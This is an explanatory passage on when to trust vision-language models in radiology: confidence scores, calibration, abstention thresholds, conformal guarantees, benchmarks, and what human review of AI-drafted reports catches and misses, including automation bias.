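If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If nine are pneumonia and one is heart failure, it is 0.33, and if the answers split five, three and two, it is 1.03. The method takes about ten times as much computation per case. It also fails when a model repeats a mistake, as the models that ignored chest X-rays did.

The last option is to train a separate program to predict whether the model's answer is right. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, did this for BLIP-2, an older model that correctly judged the relative positions of two objects in a photograph only about half the time. A separate detector located the two objects. The predictor combined four signals: whether the detected positions matched BLIP-2's answer, how much the objects overlapped, how certain the detector was, and BLIP-2's token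 probability.

Imran and Lee compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect). On 312 test images, the predictor reached 0.674, while a method that relied on stated confidence and agreement between five wordings of the question reached 0.503. For 60% of its answers to be right, BLIP-2 could answer 61.9% of the questions with the predictor, but only 3.2% with the other method.

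Removing BLIP-2's token probability from the predictor lowered its AUROC only from 0.674 to 0.668, so nearly all the useful information came from outside BLIP-2. This suggests that a hospital could use a task-specific detector for collapsed lungs to decide when to trust a vision-language model's statements about them. However, even the higher AUROC is modest, and to reach 80% accuracy, the model could answer only 12.2% of cases. The predictor also needs labelled examples from the task.

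### Calibration is not the same as separation

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that prove correct. Among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|.

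Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The three invented models below each answer 1,000 cases and get 120 wrong.

| Model | Stated confidence | Share correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% on 600 cases, 74.5% on 400 | 97% and 74.5% | 0 | 0.76 |
| B | 88% on all 1,000 | 88% | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% on 600 cases, 95% on 400 | 97% and 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.76 |

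Only the order of a model's confidence scores matters for deciding which cases to decline. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same score, so its confidence can't be used to choose which ones to decline. Model C is overconfident, but a threshold of 98% selects the same 600 cases as a threshold of 90% does for model A.

Calibration matters when someone uses the stated probability to make a decision. A doctor who would order a CT scan at any probability above 10% needs a stated 12% to mean about 12%. Developers can often correct poor calibration by relabelling the scores, for example by changing model C's 95% to 74.5%. They can't fix model B this way, because cases with the same score would still share a score after relabelling.

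### Whether abstention leads to fewer errors overall

The aim is for the model and people together to make fewer mistakes than people alone. Model A gets 120 of 1,000 cases wrong, but only 18 of the 600 it is most confident about. Radiologists reading all 1,000 would make 50 mistakes. The hospital lets the model handle those 600 and sends the other 400 to the radiologists.

| | Model's errors on its 600 cases | Radiologists' errors on the other 400 | Combined | Radiologists on all 1,000 |
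|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred cases are ordinary | 18 | 20 | 38 | 50 |
| Referred cases are harder | 18 | 40 | 58 | 50 |

If the referred cases are no harder than average for people, the radiologists make 20 mistakes on them and the total falls from 50 to 38. If those cases are hard for people too, the radiologists might make 40 mistakes, which would raise the total to 58.

The radiologists read the 400 referred cases under both arrangements, so only the 600 cases the model keeps affect the comparison. The model makes 18 mistakes on those 600. In the first row of the table, the radiologists would have made 30, so the model does better. In the second row they would have made only 10, so the model does worse. The hospital therefore has to compare the model with its radiologists on the cases the model keeps. Comparing the model's 3% selective risk with the radiologists' overall error rate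 of 5% would have favoured the model in both rows.

The second row is plausible because some images are difficult for everyone. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), published on the Israeli news site ynet, reports on a study by researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37%, although the professionals' confidence remained very high. The researchers didn't use a model's confidence to select these X-rays, and the images that are hard for a model may be different. How carefully people handle referred cases also matters.

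Selective risk can also hide which errors remain. If the model is most confident about normal X-rays, the 600 cases it keeps might include only 20 collapsed lungs, and all 18 of its mistakes might be among those 20. Its selective risk would still be 3%, but its sensitivity on those cases would be 10%. A hospital should measure sensitivity and specificity on the cases the model keeps as well as overall.

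### Guarantees from a calibration sample

A threshold that gave 3% errors on past cases may give more on new ones, partly because of luck in the sample. Choosing the best-looking of many thresholds makes this worse, since a lucky one is more likely to win. Dong and Shinnou's method, confidence-interval calibration, allows for both problems:

1. Choose a target error rate α, an acceptable probability δ that the method fails, and a list of K candidate thresholds, all before seeing the results.
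2. Run the model on a calibration sample and record the score of each answer and whether it was right.
3. For each threshold, count the n answers it would accept and the k of these that are wrong, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Of the thresholds whose bound is at most α, use the one with the highest coverage. If there is none, report that the model can't meet the target.

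The simpler of their two bounds, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, is

k/n + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

The other, the Clopper-Pearson bound, comes from the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter when errors are rare. For 18 errors in 600 answers, a single threshold and δ = 5%, the Hoeffding bound is 8.0% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.4%. The hospital could therefore claim an error rate below 5% only with the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the hospital had considered ten thresholds, that bound would rise to 5.3% and it could not make the claim.

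With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true selective risk is at most α. This guarantee holds for any source of scores, and bad scores only reduce coverage. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on commonsense questions, the language model Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered every question. With the Clopper-Pearson bound and a target of 5%, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, never met the 5% target in 100 random splits of the data.

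Returning no threshold counts as a success under this guarantee, so the average error rate can exceed the target when the procedure does return one. For the larger Vicuna-13B, the procedure found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. A weak model passes mainly when its calibration sample happens to be easy. A hospital that tried one model after another until one passed would run the same risk, so it should test that model again on fresh cases.

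Dong and Shinnou's experiments also depart from their theorem. They tested every score in the sample as a possible threshold but skipped step 3's correction for the number of thresholds. They argue that this is justified because risk changes almost steadily with the threshold. The measured error rates mostly stayed below the targets, but the proof applies most clearly to the version with a fixed list of thresholds.

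Conformal methods are a broader family that also uses a calibration sample to provide a guarantee. The classic version returns a set of answers instead of one. With 99 calibration cases, the software ranks the scores the model gave the correct diagnoses from highest to lowest and uses the 95th as a cutoff. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that scores at or above the cutoff. If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the correct diagnosis's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so the list contains the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

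A hospital could refer every patient whose list has more than one diagnosis, but fewer than 95% of the remaining answers might be correct. Among 1,000 patients, 50 lists might omit the correct diagnosis. If 600 lists contain a single diagnosis and all 50 failures are among them, 8.3% of the answers given are wrong. Controlling the error rate among the answers given, called selective risk, requires a method designed for it, such as Dong and Shinnou's.

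All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new scanner, a flu epidemic or a move to another hospital can break this assumption. So can a software update, because the calibration was done on the old model. The guarantees also apply only to the average over all accepted cases, so the error rate can be much higher for a small group, such as children.

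### Looking again before abstaining

A strict error target can force a model to decline most cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on 1,440 claims that an object was present in a photograph, half of them false. They scored each claim by how much its probability rose when the model received the photograph instead of a black image. To keep errors below 5%, the system had to decline 82% of the claims.

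Xu and colleagues had the software recheck any claim with a borderline score. It cropped the photograph in five ways, enlarged each crop, scored the claim again on each one and kept the highest score. A small dog that was hard to detect in the whole picture might be clear in one of the crops.

Keeping the old threshold after adding this step invalidates the guarantee. The highest of several scores can never be lower than the first one, so more claims pass the threshold, including false ones. Applying the same zooming rule to the calibration cases and setting the threshold again restores the guarantee. The next table shows the share of claims that the system asserted in a test with 3,000 photographs.

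| Target error rate | No zooming | Zooming with a new threshold | Zooming with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

The error rate in the last column exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data, even though that column looks best. With a new threshold, the system met the target in every split. At the two looser targets it asserted more claims than it did without zooming, but at the 5% target it asserted fewer, because choosing among several zooming rules requires a larger statistical correction. Xu and colleagues also tried scanning all the scores without a correction. With this shortcut, the system asserted 32% of claims at the 5% target but missed the target in 21% of splits, about twice the 10% they had allowed.

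Half the claims in the first test were false, which makes a 5% error target unusually hard to meet. In captions the model wrote itself, 20.6% of the checked claims were false. With a 10% error target, zooming raised the share of these claims that the system could assert from 24% to 34%. With a 5% target, the system could not certify any claims, with or without zooming.

Zooming doesn't help with left and right. Xu and colleagues instead mirrored the photograph, which should make a true "left of" claim less likely and a false one more likely. The AUROC for such claims rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning pictures upside down to test "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, probably because upside-down scenes are too unlike the model's training data. Mirroring might fail on chest X-rays for the same reason, since it puts the heart on the wrong side.

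### Whether confidence falls when evidence is missing

A useful confidence score should fall when part of an image is missing or unreadable. Ortiz tested this by cutting the number of video frames from as many as 18 to 6, and concluded that the model doesn't "know when it does not know". The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 and the mean fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Confidence from token probabilities, which Ortiz measured in separate runs, rose from 0.870 to 0.876.

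The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because accuracy hardly fell either, going from 82.4% to 81.3% in the runs with token probabilities. Many of the questions can evidently be answered from six frames, so there was little reason for confidence to drop. At the 0.71 threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% while selective risk stayed at about 9%, which is what a hospital would want. Ortiz's example of a failure is a question about two dogs. The model's answer became wrong when frames were missing, but its confidence also fell from 1.00 to 0.70, so the threshold would have caught the mistake.

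In a harder test that removed the second half of each video, accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points, while confidence from token probabilities fell by only 1.0. This suggests that confidence responds too little to missing evidence, although the drop in accuracy is uncertain with 300 questions.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses simulated physical events, such as balls falling through pegs, to ensure that its unanswerable questions really can't be answered. It contains 1,404 pairs of questions, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question. In half of the pairs, the second question is unanswerable because a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early. In the other half, both questions use the same video, but one is faulty, for example because it asks about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

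Their score rewards a model only if it tells the two versions apart:

score = accuracy on answerable questions × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined),

with negative values set to 0. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention abstention. Scores rose when the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table gives results before and after that change for four models.

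| Model | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 65% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

The instruction has little downside for the first three models, so a hospital should include one like it. But Gemma, a small open model, also began to decline a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Scores without the instruction are low partly because the questions seem to ask for a best guess, which a person might reasonably give if asked where a ball will land.

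Missing visual evidence also seems to be harder to notice than a faulty question, a difference that doesn't show up in the averages. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, GPT-5 Pro declined 0.4% of the questions whose video stopped before the outcome, compared with 23.8% of the faulty questions. Missing visual evidence is the more common of the two problems in radiology.

Pramono and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable cases by the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 when trained on one kind of scene and tested on another. Strengthening or weakening the corresponding pattern of activity made the model abstain more or less often. The model therefore computes something related to missing evidence that often doesn't affect its answer. A hospital should expect a lower score,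 because 0.91 is the best result and the researchers used the test data to choose which layer of the network to read. This kind of probe also detects questions that nobody could answer, whereas many medical errors occur on images that a radiologist can read easily.

### RadLE with the option to decline

The first version of RadLE, by Datta and colleagues, measured only accuracy. The highest accuracy of any model rose from 30% to 57% during 2025, compared with 83% for radiologists.

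RadLE 2.0, which followed in July 2026, has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, 16 models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

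These totals are not accuracies. The maximum works out at ten points per case, and a reader who answered every case with full confidence and got 75% right would score 1,000. A model could reach 760 by getting 138 cases right and 62 wrong, or by getting 90 right and 14 wrong and declining the other 96. The first way, 31% of its answers would be wrong, and the second way, 13%.

A different model led on each of the three main measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 led on the confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A hospital that wanted a model to refer difficult cases would have missed the leader on the handover index if it had chosen by accuracy alone.

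The open models and those trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. The RadLE team reports that several models would have scored much better by declining more often. Under this scoring rule, declining a group of fully confident answers raises the total only if more than half of them are wrong, so these models must have given many answers that were more likely to be wrong than right.

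The scoring rule is lenient by medical standards. A wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains, so a model should answer with full confidence whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong diagnosis did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and the ranking of the models might change. Outsiders can't judge how much of the gap between models is due to chance until the team publishes its full paper.

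### The cost of declining too often

A system that declines every case makes no mistakes but is useless. Evaluators can easily miss that a system declines too often if they report only how many wrong answers it prevented. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) also counted the correct answers that the system blocked.

Zhang used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions that included "none of the above". A linear probe used the probabilities of the model's first token to estimate whether the question was answerable. If the estimate was below a threshold, the software replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

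| Threshold | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 54.6% | – |
| Set to lose no correct answers on the calibration sample | 61.9% | 0 |
| Set to lose at most 0.5% on the calibration sample | 74.1% | 8 |
| The probe's default | 92.2% | 298 |

The last three rows use the same probe, so the difference between losing 8 correct answers and losing 298 comes entirely from the threshold. The default threshold declined about 915 more unanswerable questions than the 0.5% setting and lost 290 more correct answers, which may be a good tradeoff.

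But nearly half the questions in this test were unanswerable. If only 5% of a hospital's questions were unanswerable, the default setting would block about nine more bad answers per 1,000 questions than the 0.5% setting, but also about 49 more correct ones. As with predictive value, the right threshold depends on how common unanswerable questions are where the hospital uses the model.

It also depends on what happens to a declined case. Let e be the probability that the model is wrong about a case, h the probability that a radiologist would be wrong about it, and r the cost of the referral as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Referring the case is better when

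e > h + r.

If a radiologist errs on 5% of referred cases and a referral does 2% as much harm as a mistake, the system should decline whenever its chance of error is above 7%. If the images are so difficult that the radiologist would err on 30% of them, the threshold rises to 32%. In a hospital where referred scans wait two weeks, each referral does much more harm, and a low threshold could cause more harm through delay than it prevents by avoiding mistakes.

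## What human review catches and what it misses

A system that refers only its uncertain cases to radiologists still misses the mistakes it makes with confidence. To catch those, a hospital needs a human in the loop, a person who can check or change the model's output before it takes effect. How much this helps depends on when the person looks at the image and how much of the model's output they have already seen.

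### Four ways to divide the work

One option is for the model to draft the report and for a radiologist to compare the draft with the scan, correct it and sign it. If the draft puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side, the radiologist can easily catch the mistake by looking at the image. To catch an omitted finding, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no draft.

A hospital can also have the radiologist write a report before seeing the model's output. The model then checks the same image, and the radiologist looks again wherever the model's findings differ from the report. This can catch some of the radiologist's omissions, and the radiologist can reject the model's false alarms. If both miss a tumour, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

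A model can also sort the cases while people read all of them. It scores each scan on arrival, and the software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue or assigns a second reader to suspicious ones. The radiologist can still find a collapsed lung that the model missed, but only after the scan has waited for hours at the back of the queue. If the model wrongly scores a scan as low-risk, a single reader has to find the disease.

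Finally, the model can handle some cases alone and refer the rest to people, using a threshold like those in the previous section. People can catch errors only in the cases referred to them. The hospital learns of the other errors when a patient returns with worse symptoms or when radiologists reread a random sample. If the model keeps 600 cases a week and is wrong about 3% of them, rereading 5% of the 600 would find about one of the 18 errors each week.

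### How many errors remain

When a model drafts and a person edits, the share of finished reports that are wrong is

remaining error = draft error rate × share of errors missed + errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose 8% of drafts are wrong and the reviewers add no errors of their own. If they catch 75% of the errors, 2% of the finished reports are wrong. If they catch only 40%, 4.8% are wrong.

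Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the radiologists would be wrong without the drafts. *RadCLARE*, which presents a tool for finding errors in radiology reports, cites an estimate of 3% to 5% for the average daily error rate, so assume 4%. *RadCLARE* also cites estimates as high as 10% to 15%, so a hospital should measure its own rate. The catch rate at which drafting makes no difference is

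break-even catch rate = 1 − (unaided error rate − errors added) / draft error rate.

If reviewers add no errors, they have to catch 1 − 4/8, or half, of the existing errors to break even. If they also make 0.5% of reports wrong by changing correct statements, they have to catch 56%.

The average catch rate depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of invented findings but only 30% of omissions, and 8% of drafts contain one of these errors. If 3% of drafts contain an invented finding and another 5% an omission, 3.8% of the finished reports are wrong, slightly fewer than without the model. If 1% contain an invented finding and another 7% an omission, 5.0% are wrong.

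A more accurate model can increase errors in finished reports if people check its drafts less carefully. Suppose a new version cuts the share of drafts with an error from 8% to 4%, but reviewers trust it more and catch 40% of the errors instead of 75%. The share of finished reports with an error then rises from 2.0% to 2.4%.

Careful checking also takes time. The next table continues the invented example for 1,000 reports.

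| Arrangement | Minutes per report | Total hours | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 3 | 50 | 40 |
| Draft, careful check (catches 75%) | 2.5 | 42 | 20 |
| Draft, quick check (catches 40%) | 1 | 17 | 48 |

The careful check saves 8 hours and halves the number of wrong reports. The quick check saves another 25 hours but leaves 28 more reports wrong. A manager who records only the time per report would prefer the quick check.

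*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. If 8% of drafts were wrong, these rates would leave 0.9% and 1.6% of reports wrong. But the readers' task was to find errors, and spelling mistakes are easy to see without the image. A busy radiologist probably catches fewer of the errors that matter.

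### What happened when radiologists edited drafts

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues tested AI drafting of X-ray reports during routine work at Northwestern's 12-hospital system in Chicago. They had trained their own model on the system's X-rays and reports. The model is tiny by current standards, and its text-writing part has 125 million parameters. It received the X-ray, one earlier image, and basic details such as the reason for the examination.

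The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists had written from drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with the same number of earlier reports by the same radiologists. Both sets had the same balance of chest and other X-rays. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere between about 8 and 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no clear change over time, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the drop.

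Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality, but a sample of this size can miss a modest loss of accuracy. If 5% of 400 unaided reports and 5% of 400 assisted reports had a serious error, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3 percentage points either way. The raters also gave identical scores for clinical accuracy to only 61.4% of the reports.

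The researchers also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a finished report to correct it, and found 16 among the earlier reports and 17 among the assisted ones. This is weak evidence that quality was unchanged, because radiologists write an addendum only when somebody notices the mistake. If 4% of the earlier reports were wrong, about 480 had errors, and addenda corrected one in thirty of them.

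Radiologists' edits to the typical chest draft amounted to 31 words for every 100 the model had written, compared with 63 for drafts of other body parts. The radiologists therefore didn't just sign the drafts. But many of their edits may have concerned style, and the published results don't include the share of draft errors they caught.

In Huang and colleagues' study, radiologists chose the template that contained the drafts rather than receiving drafts at random, so they may have used it more often for X-rays that suited it. The results also come from one hospital system, and the researchers call for longer studies to see whether the model's performance drifts.

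The same group later studied drafts for CT scans, which take much longer to report. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* gives the saving as 5.7 minutes per report. The rate of addenda didn't change, which is again only limited reassurance. An earlier pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), also found that radiologists finished chest CT reports faster when editing a draft than when starting from a standard template. Its drafts were simulated, so it is better evidence about editing than about any particular model.

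AI drafting help doesn't save time for everyone. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a vision-language model that suggests the next words in grey while the radiologist types. Three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays with and without it. Writing time fell by 7.8% on average, which was not statistically significant. The radiologist who accepted 68% of the suggestions spent 27% less time writing. The one who accepted 41% took 9% longer, possibly by chance, but still rated the tool four out of five for speeding up writing.

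Radiologists who accept suggestions without checking them also save time, so the time saved is not evidence that they should accept more. Pellegrini and colleagues measured quality only by automatic comparison with the original reports. They also found that the tool reduced writing time by 18% on complex reports and increased it on simple ones. But they defined complex reports as those that took longest to write without help. Some of these had probably taken long by chance and would have been faster on a second attempt anyway, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

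### What the companies claim

Aidoc says that First Read, its system for drafting radiology reports, makes the finished reports more accurate. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) contains the company's announcement of a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialists who didn't know which reports had started as First Read drafts found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with the system and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

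Aidoc measured the right outcome, the quality of the report after a radiologist had edited the draft. The size of the effect is uncertain until a full paper shows how the company chose the two groups. If the First Read group had better radiologists or easier scans, its reports would have had fewer discrepancies even without the drafts.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, owned by the American radiology company Radiology Partners, published larger claims in November 2026. Its researchers ran vision-language models on 237,905 CT and X-ray exams that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the model, the original report or both had flagged a finding. The company's main result is an "enhanced detection rate" that averaged about 40% across 50 conditions and was 46.5% for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

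The rate counts the additional findings that the models made and the panels confirmed, apparently as a percentage of the findings in the original reports. It can't be a share of all findings, because it reached 109.6% for one condition. If radiologists had correctly reported 100 collapsed lungs and the model found 46 others, the rate would be 46%. It would still be 46% if the model had missed 60 of the radiologists' 100, or raised 500 false alarms. The rate also leaves out findings that both the model and the radiologist missed, because the panels had no reason to review those cases.

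Mosaic reports that 3.7% of the drafts for X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' original reports. If these figures are right, even a radiologist who signed every draft unread would make fewer such errors than before. A hospital should want independent confirmation before relying on this, because Mosaic sells the system and the figures come from its internal study.

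The company also reports that radiologists became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays. It counted only radiologists who had read at least 50 exams with drafts, which may leave out people who tried the system and gave up. By late October 2026 the models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams. The company has not published an error rate for the reports radiologists signed after editing those drafts, though its system could supply the cases for such a study.

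### When the radiologist reads first

Russo, in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, describes a study that provides some of the numbers Mosaic's rate leaves out. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran an Aidoc detector on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels in the brain. The detector looks only for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery wall bulges outwards. Radiologists read the scans as usual and never saw its alerts. When the two disagreed, specialists decided who was right. The published percentages imply these counts:

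| | Aneurysms found | Aneurysms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 140 | 55 | 11 |
| Detector | 165 | 30 | 46 |

The 55 aneurysms that only the detector found would have raised the radiologists' total by 39%, the same kind of figure as Mosaic's. To find them, the radiologists would have had to review 101 extra alerts, about one for every 38 scans, and 46 of those alerts were false. If they had accepted 80% of the real alerts and rejected 80% of the false ones, they would have found 44 more aneurysms and added nine false alarms.

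Radiologists who read the scans first also report the 30 aneurysms that the detector missed. If they started from a report drafted by the detector, they might overlook some of these. The counts still overstate how well the radiologists and the detector would do together, because the total of 195 excludes any aneurysm that neither found.

### When the model sorts the cases

The Northwestern team also tested whether their drafts could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. Software searched the text of 97,651 drafts for an unexpected collapsed lung that needed immediate attention. It ran without alerting anyone and flagged 78 X-rays, about one a day. The radiologists' reports confirmed a collapsed lung in 56 of them. The software flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's criteria for an urgent alert. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had described the collapse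 as small, suspected or uncertain.

The flags were available after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this. The study does not show how much faster doctors would have acted, because they never received the alerts.

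AI alerts don't always speed up care. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* covers a study of 9,954 head CT scans from 2021, before and after a hospital installed a detector for bleeding inside the skull. The system notified radiologists of positive results in a pop-up window, but neither their accuracy nor their speed improved. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial at four stroke centres in which clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner with an AI system. That system also messaged the whole treatment team, which may explain the earlier treatment.

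The strongest evidence for letting a model sort cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports its main result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a detector assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

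The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. A rise in this rate would suggest that the new arrangement was missing dangerous tumours.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
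| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises. In that analysis, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

Gommers and colleagues decided in advance that the AI arrangement would be acceptable if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met this condition. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

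Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by much less than that. Some of the extra tumours may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, and a few might never have harmed the patient. The trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or whether fewer women died.

MASAI tested a detector built specifically for mammograms. It supports letting a model decide how many people look at each image, as long as at least one always does, but it provides no evidence about the accuracy of vision-language models. A hospital that replaced the detector with a general chatbot could not assume it would get the same results.

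The evidence for leaving cases entirely to a model also comes from a task-specific detector. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, without a specialist reviewing its answers. It detected 87.2% of those who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A specialist who examines the people with positive results can catch the false alarms, but nobody examines the people with negative results until their next screening, unless they notice a loss of vision first.

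### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers often follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Aidoc (2026) itself lists this among the known risks of AI-drafted reports. Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on it in radiology. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

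| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, which also summarises the experiment, says the radiologists were roughly 80% accurate when they received correct advice. Part of the gap may therefore exist because correct suggestions helped them.

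The experiment also differed from hospital work. It used no real AI system, the ratings had no consequences for patients, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. Going by the figures, the most experienced radiologists rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly at that error rate. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, they would have rated about 80% correctly. But people may trust a system more when its errors are rare, so each wrong suggestion might be harder to catch in practice.

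False AI marks influenced experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless variations in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the marks and 23.3% with them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a small effect on experts is still possible.

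Reviewers also relax when a system marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. If people who edit a vision-language model's drafts behave similarly, they would catch fewer than half of its omissions. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

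Bad advice from people can be just as harmful as bad advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate under either label. Senior radiologists may therefore be open to the same bias when they edit a trainee's draft. In a teaching hospital, a fair comparison for an AI draft is a trainee's draft edited by the same people.

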